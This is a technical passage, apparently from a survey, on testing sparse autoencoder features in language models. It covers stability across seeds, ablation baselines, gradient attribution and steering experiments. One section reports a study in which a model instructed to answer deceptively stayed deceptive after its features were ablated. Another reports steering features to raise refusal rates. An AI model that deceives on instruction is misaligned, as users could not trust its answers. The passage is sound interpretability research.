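Researchers also train several SAEs on the same hidden states, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and look for features that reappear. The features come out in a different order each time, so researchers first have to match them. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

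By this rule, two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of them. SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine SAEs for that model, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell as SAEs got wider or had more active features, and rose with longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar trend with width. The share of features matched fell from 91.8% at 512 features to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the widest SAEs also had twice as many active features.

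A high interpretability score doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a different label. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the hidden states, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

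Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, respond that researchers should treat consistency across seeds as a standard requirement. If features change with every run, other researchers can't replicate findings about them, and the work of labeling them has to start again each time. Song and colleagues propose measuring agreement by the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, under the best one-to-one matching of the M features in each SAE:

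(1/M) · Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

where m(i) is the partner of feature i. They report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. This sounds much better than 30%, but the two numbers measure different things. If 60% of features had a cosine of 0.98 with their partners and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared.

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose a dictionary never produces the same hidden state from two different lists of k active features. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct a rich enough set of examples perfectly, they must contain the same features, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee they will agree.

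On artificial data with 16 true features, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs. On real models, however, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found ReLU more consistent on GPT-2. With about 60 active features, 0.3% of ReLU features reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, compared with 9.8% of TopK features. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892), so choosing an SAE by consistency alone can mean choosing a less accurate one.

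Agreement between SAEs is only meaningful if their starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that many decoder directions were still close to their starting values after 10% of training. Two SAEs with the same starting weights can therefore resemble each other partly because neither has moved far from those weights.

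For the same reason, agreement between different seeds is evidence of learning. If two features each kept a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starting directions, they could be expected to share at most their learned parts, for a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Features that reach a cosine of 0.7 across seeds must have moved much further from their starting directions than a soft-frozen decoder allows.

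### When several dictionaries fit equally well

SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when their features are not noise. If hidden states are spread evenly over a plane, one SAE might use three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another uses 60, 180 and 300. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active features. But no feature in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so none would count as shared.

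*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this explanation with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but about half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and about a tenth in at most 5%. The features that almost never reappeared still tended to lie in the same region of the hidden-state space from seed to seed. But that region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, so this overlap is weaker evidence than agreement on a plane would be. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

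The paper reproduces the effect on artificial data, where 80 true features point in general directions and 20 share a single plane. SAEs found the 80 reliably, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 were also real features, but the SAEs could not identify their true directions within the plane. So disagreement between seeds shows that SAE training didn't single out a true set of features, but it doesn't prove that the model has none. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

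Stability also helped distinguish a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores failed to do. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though feature labels could still score highly.

### Choosing a baseline for a claim

Each baseline removes a different kind of learning, so the right one depends on the claim.

| Claim about a feature | Comparison | Result that would support the claim |
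|---|---|---|
| Its label predicts when it fires | Another feature's label, scored on the same passages | The feature's own label scores clearly higher |
| It reflects something the language model learned | An SAE trained on the same model with random weights | No feature in that SAE has a similar firing pattern |
| SAE training found its firing pattern | An SAE with a frozen encoder | The best frozen feature does clearly worse on the same test |
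| SAE training found its direction | An SAE with a frozen decoder | The trained direction does clearly better on a test that uses the decoder |
| It does not depend on the SAE's starting weights | SAEs trained from other seeds | It reappears in most of them |

To test a claim about one feature, researchers have to compare it with individual features from the random model's SAE, not with averages. Directions in a random model have no fixed relation to those in the trained one, so researchers should match features by the passages on which they fire. Suppose a trained model has a feature labeled "legal language", and the random model's SAE has one that fires on nearly the same passages because both respond to the word "plaintiff". Even if the label scored well and the feature reappeared with every seed, there would be no evidence that the model had learned a concept of legal language. The claim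 is much stronger if the trained model's feature also fires on legal passages that share no distinctive words, and no feature in the random model's SAE does. Researchers would still need ablation to test whether the model uses the feature.

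## What does removing a feature show?

A feature can pass every test described so far and still not affect what the model does. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers ablate it and measure how the output changes. The result depends on what they replace the feature with and how much they remove.

### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

In the notation used earlier, zero-ablation replaces the hidden state x with

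x − fᵢdᵢ

To ablate a set of features, researchers subtract all of their contributions at once. Mean-ablation instead sets the feature to a fixed reference value rᵢ, usually its average over some set of texts:

x + (rᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation are nearly the same for a rare feature. If its value is 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.05, so mean-ablation subtracts 4.95 where the feature is on and adds 0.05 everywhere else. For a feature that always lies between 9 and 11 and averages 10, zero-ablation removes about 10, while mean-ablation changes it by at most 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a third option, resample ablation, which replaces the feature's value with random draws from its distribution. The paper does this either at every token or only where the feature fires.

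Both formulas start from the original hidden state, so they leave the reconstruction error in place. Setting the feature to zero in the SAE's code and passing the decoder's output to the next layer instead gives x̂ − fᵢdᵢ, which removes the whole reconstruction error along with the feature. If this degrades the model as much as running on reconstructed hidden states degraded GPT-4, the damage could easily hide the effect of one feature. Comparing the result with the unablated reconstruction isolates the feature's effect, but only in a model that is already impaired.

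### Removing more than the natural difference

In the earlier worked example, a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2.0, and its average pre-activation is 1.9 in condition A and 2.1 in condition B. Suppose we compare one hidden state at each average, and the encoder and decoder directions are the same unit vector. The feature is on in B with a value of 2.1, so zero-ablation subtracts a vector of length 2.1, although the two states differ by only 0.2 along that direction. With a unit-length decoder vector, ablating any JumpReLU feature just above its threshold removes a vector about as long as the threshold value.

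Ablation therefore lowers the pre-activation from 2.1 to 0. With the narrow spread of 0.05, the new value is 38 standard deviations below the average in A. If the output changes, the model depends on something along this direction, but the small difference between A and B may not affect the output.

A matching test transfers only the observed difference. For a pair of hidden states x_A and x_B, it subtracts from x_B the vector

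[(aᵢ(x_B) − aᵢ(x_A)) / (wᵢ · dᵢ)] dᵢ

which returns the pre-activation to its value in A. One can also transfer the difference in feature values, (fᵢ(x_B) − fᵢ(x_A))dᵢ, but this includes the jump at the threshold. The table gives the length of the vector that each method subtracts.

| Method | A at 1.9, B at 2.1 | A at 4.0, B at 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 2.1 | 9.0 |
| Difference in feature values | 2.1 | 5.0 |
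| Difference in pre-activations | 0.2 | 5.0 |

The two difference methods agree when the feature is on in both conditions, but when it is off in one of them, transferring the difference in feature values is equivalent to zero-ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted, and record a component's activation on each. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint of the pair, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If the activation is 6 and the partner's is 4, setting it to zero is a dose of −5. In the JumpReLU example, zero-ablation is a dose of −20. Between +1 and −1, the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured in later parts of the model changed almost linearly with dose, but beyond −1 they leveled off. Zero-ablation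 in the JumpReLU example removes 10.5 times the natural difference (2.1 against 0.2), but because of this leveling off, dividing its effect by 10.5 wouldn't reliably give the effect of the natural difference. They tested neurons and attention heads rather than SAE features, but the scale applies to any direction in the hidden state.

### Patching the difference in a medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, transferred the difference in feature values to study why a medical model contradicts itself. MedGemma 4B answers questions about chest X-rays, and they collected 158 cases in which rewording a yes/no question changed its answer. One JumpReLU feature at layer 17 responded strongly to formal phrasing. Its value was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". They patched the hidden state of each reworded question as follows:

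x_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original)d

If the rewording lowered the feature's activation, this formula adds the missing amount back. The researchers preferred this to patching in the SAE's full reconstruction, which gave 2.4 times as much variance in control experiments.

On average, the patch recovered 44.8% of the margin between the "yes" and "no" logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities). It restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. In the 43 cases where it recovered less than a quarter of the margin, the feature had changed by 82 on average, compared with 241 in the high-recovery cases. Changes that large are unlikely to be borderline flips, although we would need the threshold and the margins to confirm this.

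As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied the same patch to 158 question pairs with consistent answers, and the margin moved by only 0.03 logits on average. This is informative only if the feature changed about as much in those pairs, since otherwise the patch was also smaller. In a more convincing test, they set the feature to zero on every input, which reduced the share of contradictory answers from 15.6% to 10.8%. Doing the same to another feature with similar average activation left the share at 15.4%. On X-rays from a hospital in another country, zeroing the original feature reduced the share from 42.4% to 33.8%. They also report reductions from four other features, so this one is only part of the mechanism.

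### Why correlation cannot fix the effect of an ablation

An SAE has too many features to ablate one by one, so researchers usually rank them by how closely their activations track a behavior and ablate the top few. Guo and colleagues show why this ranking can miss the features that affect the behavior.

Their result about directions that the prompts never vary, mentioned earlier, has a short proof. Let F(x) be the model's output for hidden state x, let x₁ be one of the observed hidden states, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between observed hidden states. Now define a second function

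G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

F and G give identical outputs on every observed prompt, so every correlation, rank test and regression coefficient is the same for both. But an edit u changes G's output by ζ · u more than it changes F's, and the vector ζ can have any length. Unless u is a linear combination of the observed differences, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

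Correlation can also be misleading for directions that do vary. Suppose two components of the hidden state are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first component predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

Researchers who have the model itself can do better, because they can compute its gradient. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution of an edit Δ(x) as its first-order effect, averaged over prompts:

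α = average of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

In a zero-ablation, the edit at token t is −fᵢₜdᵢ, so this becomes

α = −average of Σₜ fᵢₜ (dᵢ · ∇ₜF)

where ∇ₜF is the gradient with respect to the hidden state at token t. One backward pass per prompt provides the gradients for every feature at once, while real ablations need a separate run for each feature.

Averaging a feature's values and slopes separately before multiplying them can give the wrong estimate of ablation's average effect. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on one prompt in ten and is off on the rest. The output's slope along the feature's direction is 1 where the feature is on and −0.2 where it is off. The average value is 1 and the average slope is −0.08, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated increase of 0.08 in the output after ablation. Ablation actually lowers the output by 1 on average, because the feature is on only where the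 slope is positive. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance between value and slope was larger than the product of the averages for between 17% and 52% of the feature-task pairs they studied, depending on the model.

### How well the gradient predicts real ablations

Guo and colleagues tested the estimate on four pairs of models and SAEs, using tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the answer. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe to predict this output from the hidden state's component along dᵢ at the last token, and multiplied the probe's slope by the change that ablation makes to that component. They then ablated single features at every token but the first, leaving the reconstruction error in place.

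| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with the real effect, gradient | Correlation with the real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient nearly always gave the right sign of the effect, but on the two Gemma models it estimated the size less reliably.

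The probe appears to do worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens. This problem affected about a third of the features on GPT-2 and the Gemma models. Probes that averaged over all prompt tokens almost eliminated it, but their sign still differed from the attribution's for 16% to 54% of features. Reading only the last token therefore explains part of the probe's failure, and the rest comes from treating correlation as causal effect.

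The choice of method also changes which features a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them on others. Ablating the sets chosen by attribution shifted the output by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations on average, depending on the model, while ablating those chosen by the size of the probe's coefficient shifted it by less than 0.03. The attribution sets also had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. This is expected, because attribution picks features for the size of their predicted effect. But the other sets had surprisingly little effect, partly because features with large probe coefficients seldom fired on the held-out prompts.

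### The "Turkish" example

Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For this task, Guo and colleagues ranked the features with FDFI, a measure of importance that accounts for correlations among features. They then compared the top-ranked feature with the one ranked 23rd.

| | Ranked first | Ranked 23rd |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector removed, over all tokens | 97 | 24 |
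| Probability of "Turkish" after ablation | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Change predicted by the gradient | 0.012 | 0.224 |
| Actual change | 0.015 | 0.201 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations of the log-probability. Ablating the first feature removed a vector four times as long as the other feature's, but it barely affected the answer because moving in that direction hardly changes the output. The other feature had been making "Turkish" less likely, so removing it made the answer more likely. The ranking and the vector lengths would not have shown these effects.

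Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that only this combination of model and task satisfied, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. In the same task, they ablated two different sets of ten features for the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The gradient predicted that both ablations would make "Italian" more likely, but they lowered its probability from 0.622 to 0.562 and 0.593, respectively. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it is best used to choose candidates for real ablations.

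### Features that match a concept but never fire

Another shortcut is to assume that a feature represents a known concept if its decoder direction lies close to the concept's direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this assumption on a toy model that compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features, matched each concept to the feature with the closest direction, then presented each concept alone and ablated its match. Bal called a match causally inert if the feature never fired on the concept, since ablating it then has no effect.

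In the first run, 17 of 22 matches were inert in a deliberately poor SAE with k = 13, compared with two of 22 in a good SAE with k = 4. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as having passed the usual threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but only one did, with a cosine of 0.92.

Bal also found a bug in the companion steering test. The matching step ignored the sign of the cosine, so a feature pointing exactly opposite to a concept counted as a perfect match. The steering code assumed that every match pointed the same way as its concept. In the test case that exposed the bug, steering pushed the output below zero and the toy model's ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Bal fixed this by recording the sign and requiring the steering code to use it.

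A second audit, with settings that made training reproducible, found that three of the 18 matches that passed the bar in the poor SAE were inert, as were two of the 22 in the good one. The poor SAE had changed a great deal since the earlier experiments, in which only 11% of concepts passed the bar at k = 13. Each inert rate comes from a single training run and could easily differ in another.

All five inert matches in the second audit arose because the toy model had stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions along a shared axis. The SAE learned one feature for each axis, and because a feature's activation cannot be negative, it fired for only one of the two concepts. The other concept's cosine with the feature was near −1, which counted as a match because the measure ignored sign. Using the signed cosine would have excluded all five. The audit is therefore strong evidence for checking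 signs and firing rates, but weaker evidence that geometric matches fail when the sign is right. Ablation also failed to show that steering these features backward produced the second concept.

Bal then tried 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5. One of those was inert, but seven is too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Removing features for a single token

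Features that respond to a single word are simple to test, because that word is a natural choice of output to measure. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features whose decoder directions lay close to one token's embedding. They zero-ablated each feature wherever it fired and measured the logit of its token. As controls, they ablated random features from the same SAE with average activations within a factor of two of the tested feature's. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating the single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls.

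The way the features were selected accounts for part of this result. Gemma models use the same vectors to embed tokens and to predict them, so subtracting a direction close to a token's vector tends to lower that token's logit, especially in late layers, where little computation follows. Cho and colleagues tested for this effect using controls that were equally close to token embeddings, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

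A statistically significant effect can still be small. Content nouns made up about half of the features tested, and ablating one lowered its token's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of predicting that token by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

The effect also depended on depth. With the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But the total disruption to subsequent layers was about seven times as large for early features as for late ones. Early features also have seven to nine times as many layers after them. If the total is a sum over those layers, their number alone could explain the difference for Gemma Scope, but not the sixteenfold difference that Cho and colleagues found with BatchTopK SAEs.

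Cho and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state still predicted the token after the ablation. They converted the hidden state directly into token predictions at the same layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. The rank stayed within this limit for 96% to 98% of features with Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. The figure for Gemma 3 1B was 91%. They call this recovery, but they measure it before any later layer can respond. A high figure means that the rest of the hidden state already carried the token or that the feature had contributed little.

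The Llama Scope SAEs in these full-depth tests belonged to Llama-based models, so the difference could come from the models instead of the SAEs. Comparisons within one model had mixed results. For 627 matched tokens, ablating BatchTopK features had larger effects than ablating Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features. But when Cho and colleagues changed only the activation function, in a test with 142 features, ablating JumpReLU features had larger effects than ablating TopK features. The activation function alone therefore doesn't explain the differences. The remaining candidates are the training data, the SAE's width and other training choices. Anyone who switches to another SAE has to repeat the ablation, even for a feature tied to the same word.

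### What a null result leaves open

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features, one at a time, in a model that classifies aircraft. None of the ablations changed any predictions, but the model may still use what these features represent.

Ablating a feature may have no effect because the information it carries is redundant. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever either of two features is on. Ablating one does nothing as long as the other is on, but ablating both makes the answer wrong. The second copy may also be in the reconstruction error, which a correct ablation leaves unchanged. Ablating related features together tests whether another feature carries the information, and training a classifier on the ablated hidden state shows whether the information is still there in any form.

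Later parts of the model may also offset the loss. Earlier researchers saw components change after an ablation and called this self-repair. In the True/False task described above, Ahmad and colleagues found that much of it comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. For example, suppose a feature adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer and a later component subtracts a third of whatever the feature adds. Ablation then lowers the logit by only 2.0, which understates the feature's direct contribution, even though the later component works as before. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 opposed the ablated neurons in this proportional way and 16 reinforced them. They had picked directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so this ratio may not hold elsewhere. Holding later components at their original values during the ablation would show the feature's direct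 effect of 3.0.

The effects of features can also cancel when they are removed together. *Decodability is Not Causality* ablates larger and larger sets of features that both a truth probe and the model's True/False answer depend on. The share of changed answers rose until the set had about 96 features, then fell because the features added later pushed the answer the other way.

Finally, the researcher may be measuring the wrong output. If an ablation cuts the margin between two answers from 3.0 to 0.5, the model's answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers misses the effect. The logit of a feature's own token can also be the wrong choice. When a feature fires on "cat", the model is usually predicting the next word, so the logit for "cat" measures how likely the model is to repeat "cat". The feature could matter a great deal for predicting "purred" without affecting that logit.

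### Choosing controls

A positive result needs a control too, because removing any sizable vector can disturb a model. The best controls are features that fire about as often and as strongly as the ones being tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses such controls for features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. On one task, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average. The effect varied widely across tasks and SAE designs, and the smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points.

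A control that matches only the number of ablated features is much weaker than one that also matches the size of the removed vector. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating 16 features shared by the probe and the model changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for 16 random ones. But if an SAE has 16,384 features and perhaps 100 are active, a random set of 16 would contain only 0.1 active features on average. Most random ablations would then remove nothing, so the 1% is little evidence of what removing a vector of the same size would do. The probe-only features are a more useful comparison, and the gap between them and the shared features was narrower on held-out statements, where ablating the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

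In a sample of 800 statements, the ablation changed 86 answers from True to False and only four from False to True. Random damage would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided change, so the features affect which word the model gives. But removing them does not make the model honest, since it had been told to answer deceptively and its answers were no more accurate after the ablation.

Testing on unrelated tasks helps separate a specific effect from general damage. If ablating a "legal language" feature lowers accuracy on contract questions and on arithmetic by the same amount, the ablation has probably just impaired the model. Bal's toy audit measures specificity as the change in the target output divided by the average change in all the others. The median ratio was 134 in the good SAE. For the seven matched features in GPT-2 it was 1.6, so a typical ablation affected its own concept only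 slightly more than the others.

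## What does adding a feature show?

Ablation tests a feature only on text where it is on. Steering can test it on any text, because it adds the feature's direction whatever the encoder computes. The simplest version replaces the hidden state x with

x + αd̂ᵢ

where d̂ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Researchers usually steer at every token and compare the model's answers with its unsteered ones.

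Another version, clamping, works like mean-ablation but sets the feature to a chosen, usually high value v instead of its average. Where the feature is off, clamping adds vdᵢ, as plain addition does, so the two differ only where the feature is already on.

A steering strength is hard to interpret without a scale. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's highest recorded activation by a factor, so a factor of 1 adds about as much as the feature's strongest known activation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) instead uses the length of the hidden state as the scale. That length averaged 1,577 at the steered layer of Qwen3 1.7B, and most of the strengths used were no higher than 1,000. One of the steered features was labeled "philosophy of mind". Its average activation was 11.9 higher in answers with philosophical vocabulary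 than in answers to practical requests. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, a strength of 500 is 42 times that difference, although the feature's activation on single tokens can be far above the average.

### Strong steering can succeed where a natural shift does nothing

Steering adds a feature's decoder direction directly to the model's activations, bypassing the encoder and the threshold. It would give the same result if the feature fired equally often in the two conditions being compared, or never fired at all. Successful steering therefore shows that the decoder direction can change the output at the strength tested, but not that the original on-off difference was real or that it caused the behavior.

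In the earlier example with the narrow spread, the feature fires on 2% of tokens in condition A and 98% in condition B, although its mean pre-activation differs by only 0.2. Suppose that the model uses legal phrasing in 1.8% of its answers in A and 60% in B, and that each unit added along the feature's direction raises the log-odds of legal phrasing by 0.2. The table shows what happens when we steer the model in A.

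| Amount added in A | Log-odds | Answers with legal phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 (the difference in pre-activations) | −3.96 | 1.9% |
| 2.1 (the feature's typical value in B) | −3.58 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | 4.00 | 98% |

The natural difference in the feature raises the rate of the behavior by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so something else must explain the rise to 60%. A researcher could still credit the feature, because it is on in B, the behavior is common in B, and steering produces the behavior. But the steering test used a push 200 times the natural difference. If a later part of the model did not respond to pushes below 10, the natural difference would have no effect at all. To test that difference, we would need the matching test described for ablation, which transfers only the 0.2.

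Steering can also work for a simpler reason than the feature's label suggests. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) gives the example of a feature that makes a model backtrack when steered. The feature might detect uncertainty, or it might just make the word "Wait" more likely.

The tokens that activate a feature often differ from the tokens it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much steering raises the listed tokens in the model's predictions. Features rarely scored high on both. In Gemma 2, high input scores typically occurred in early layers and high output scores in late layers.

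One early feature fired on the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A late feature promoted the word "hair". Steering with it had no effect at low strength, made the model describe a girl with messy hair at a tuned strength, and made the model repeat "hair" at high strength. Failed steering therefore doesn't refute a label that describes when a feature fires, and a test at one strength can miss an effect.

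### How much strength a feature needs

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, searched for the smallest strength at which adding a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They tried eight strengths between 0.25 and 20, using features that were more active on prompts from a safety benchmark than on neutral text. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached the target, all at strengths between 2 and 10, so a test at a strength of 1 would have missed all of them. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 features did not reach the target at any strength tested.

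Features with many close neighbors among the decoder directions tended to need less steering strength. Adding α along one direction also adds α times the cosine similarity along each neighbor, and Khan and colleagues suggest that neighbors with the same effect add to the result. If so, the feature is responsible for only part of the measured effect. Khan and colleagues did not steer with random directions, so it's unclear how many of the extra refusals would have occurred after adding any vector of that size. They also discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as broken text before calculating refusal rates.

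These strengths look much smaller than those of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who measured an average hidden-state length of 772 at the same layer of the same model and steered at strengths of up to 400. The two coefficients may be in different units. Reporting the lengths of both the added vector and the hidden state would settle this.

### An "AI self-disclaimer" feature that changes the model's style

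Small chat models use a narrow vocabulary when they answer open questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" Qwen writes about consciousness and reality, while Gemma writes that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for features that were especially active in such answers, then steered with a single feature, three features together, and random directions, each at several positive and negative strengths. They call this a steering grid. The usual validation tests one feature at one strength, which is a single cell of the grid.

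One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer". The table shows how adding it at different strengths affected answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 answers per strength. Diversity is the ratio of different words to total words, relative to unsteered answers. An answer is intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its ratio of different words to total words is at least 0.60.

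| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

Adding the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others repeated the same phrases.

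The example from Gemma 2 2B is cleaner. Steering a feature with a similar label at −200 made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, compared with 6% without steering. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, diversity stayed at 0.98, and 89% of the answers were intact. The 61% with disclaimers also used "we", so the new style was often added to the old one rather than replacing it. The steering was also negative, and an ordinary SAE feature never takes a negative value. The result therefore shows the effect of steering in the opposite direction, which a label based on activating text isn't meant to describe.

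The original Qwen label may also have been poor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked two language-model labelers, who did not know which texts were steered, to describe the feature from its strongest unsteered examples. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Two labelers who saw the steered answers described philosophical contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The quoted phrase partly reflects the choice of prompts, because the steered answers included recipes and car repairs, while the unsteered examples were all introspective.

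Steering with another Qwen feature, labeled "humans creating art", raised the rate of philosophical vocabulary from 0% at −1,000 to 99% at +500, with little breakdown in the text. With one labeled "metaphysical questions", the rate dropped to 1% at +1,000, but 89% of the answers at that strength were loops or word salad. A behavior that disappears at high strength may have disappeared only because the text broke down.

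### Pushing against three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next subtracted the Qwen features "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder" together. With each at −500, some answers to practical requests kept their layout but lost their content. A tomato soup recipe included the line "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". Subtracting only one feature at −500 left practical answers intact.

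However, three directions make a longer vector than one. Their pairwise cosines are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so three unit vectors add up to a length of

√(3 + 2 × (−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) = 1.91

and the joint push has a length of about 955. The fair comparison is therefore with pushes of similar length.

| Push | Answers with placeholder codes | Answers flagged as broken | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
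| The three features, −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| "Philosophy of mind" alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 each | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The placeholder codes are specific to the three chosen features, but all five other sets broke more answers, so damage in general isn't specific to those three. The detector also looks for strings such as "Vc. 100+", which apparently come from the joint condition's own answers, so it could miss recipes that another push emptied in a different way.

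Steering can't establish Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conclusion that the three features are jointly necessary for writing text with real content. They chose the features for being more active in introspective answers than in practical ones, so the features are probably almost inactive during a soup recipe, and ablating them would remove very little. Subtracting 500 along each direction pushes the hidden state far past the point where the features' SAE activations would be zero. The test shows that this push can ruin a recipe, which could happen even if the model doesn't need the features to write one.

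On Gemma, adding three features at +200 each broke 58% of practical answers. A single feature at +200 broke none, and random directions with the same total length as the three features (345) broke 1.7%. But the single feature broke 39% at +400, so the length of the push explains much of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting three features broke 20.8% of practical answers, subtracting a single feature at the same length broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. Diversity was almost the same after subtracting three features (0.30) or one (0.27), and much higher with random directions (0.90). Adding the three features, however, reduced diversity more than adding the single feature did, to 0.42 against 0.79.

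The effect of adding these features therefore depends on their directions as well as the length of the added vector. On Qwen, only the placeholder codes support this conclusion, because random directions did about as much damage by the other two measures.

### Coherence measures and failed predictions

The detector for broken text flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times. It missed answers that kept repeating whole phrases. With the three Qwen features at +500, it flagged no practical answers, even though diversity had fallen to 0.35. Diversity can also miss broken text. Another set of three features had a diversity of 1.17, above normal, but the detector flagged 54% of its answers.

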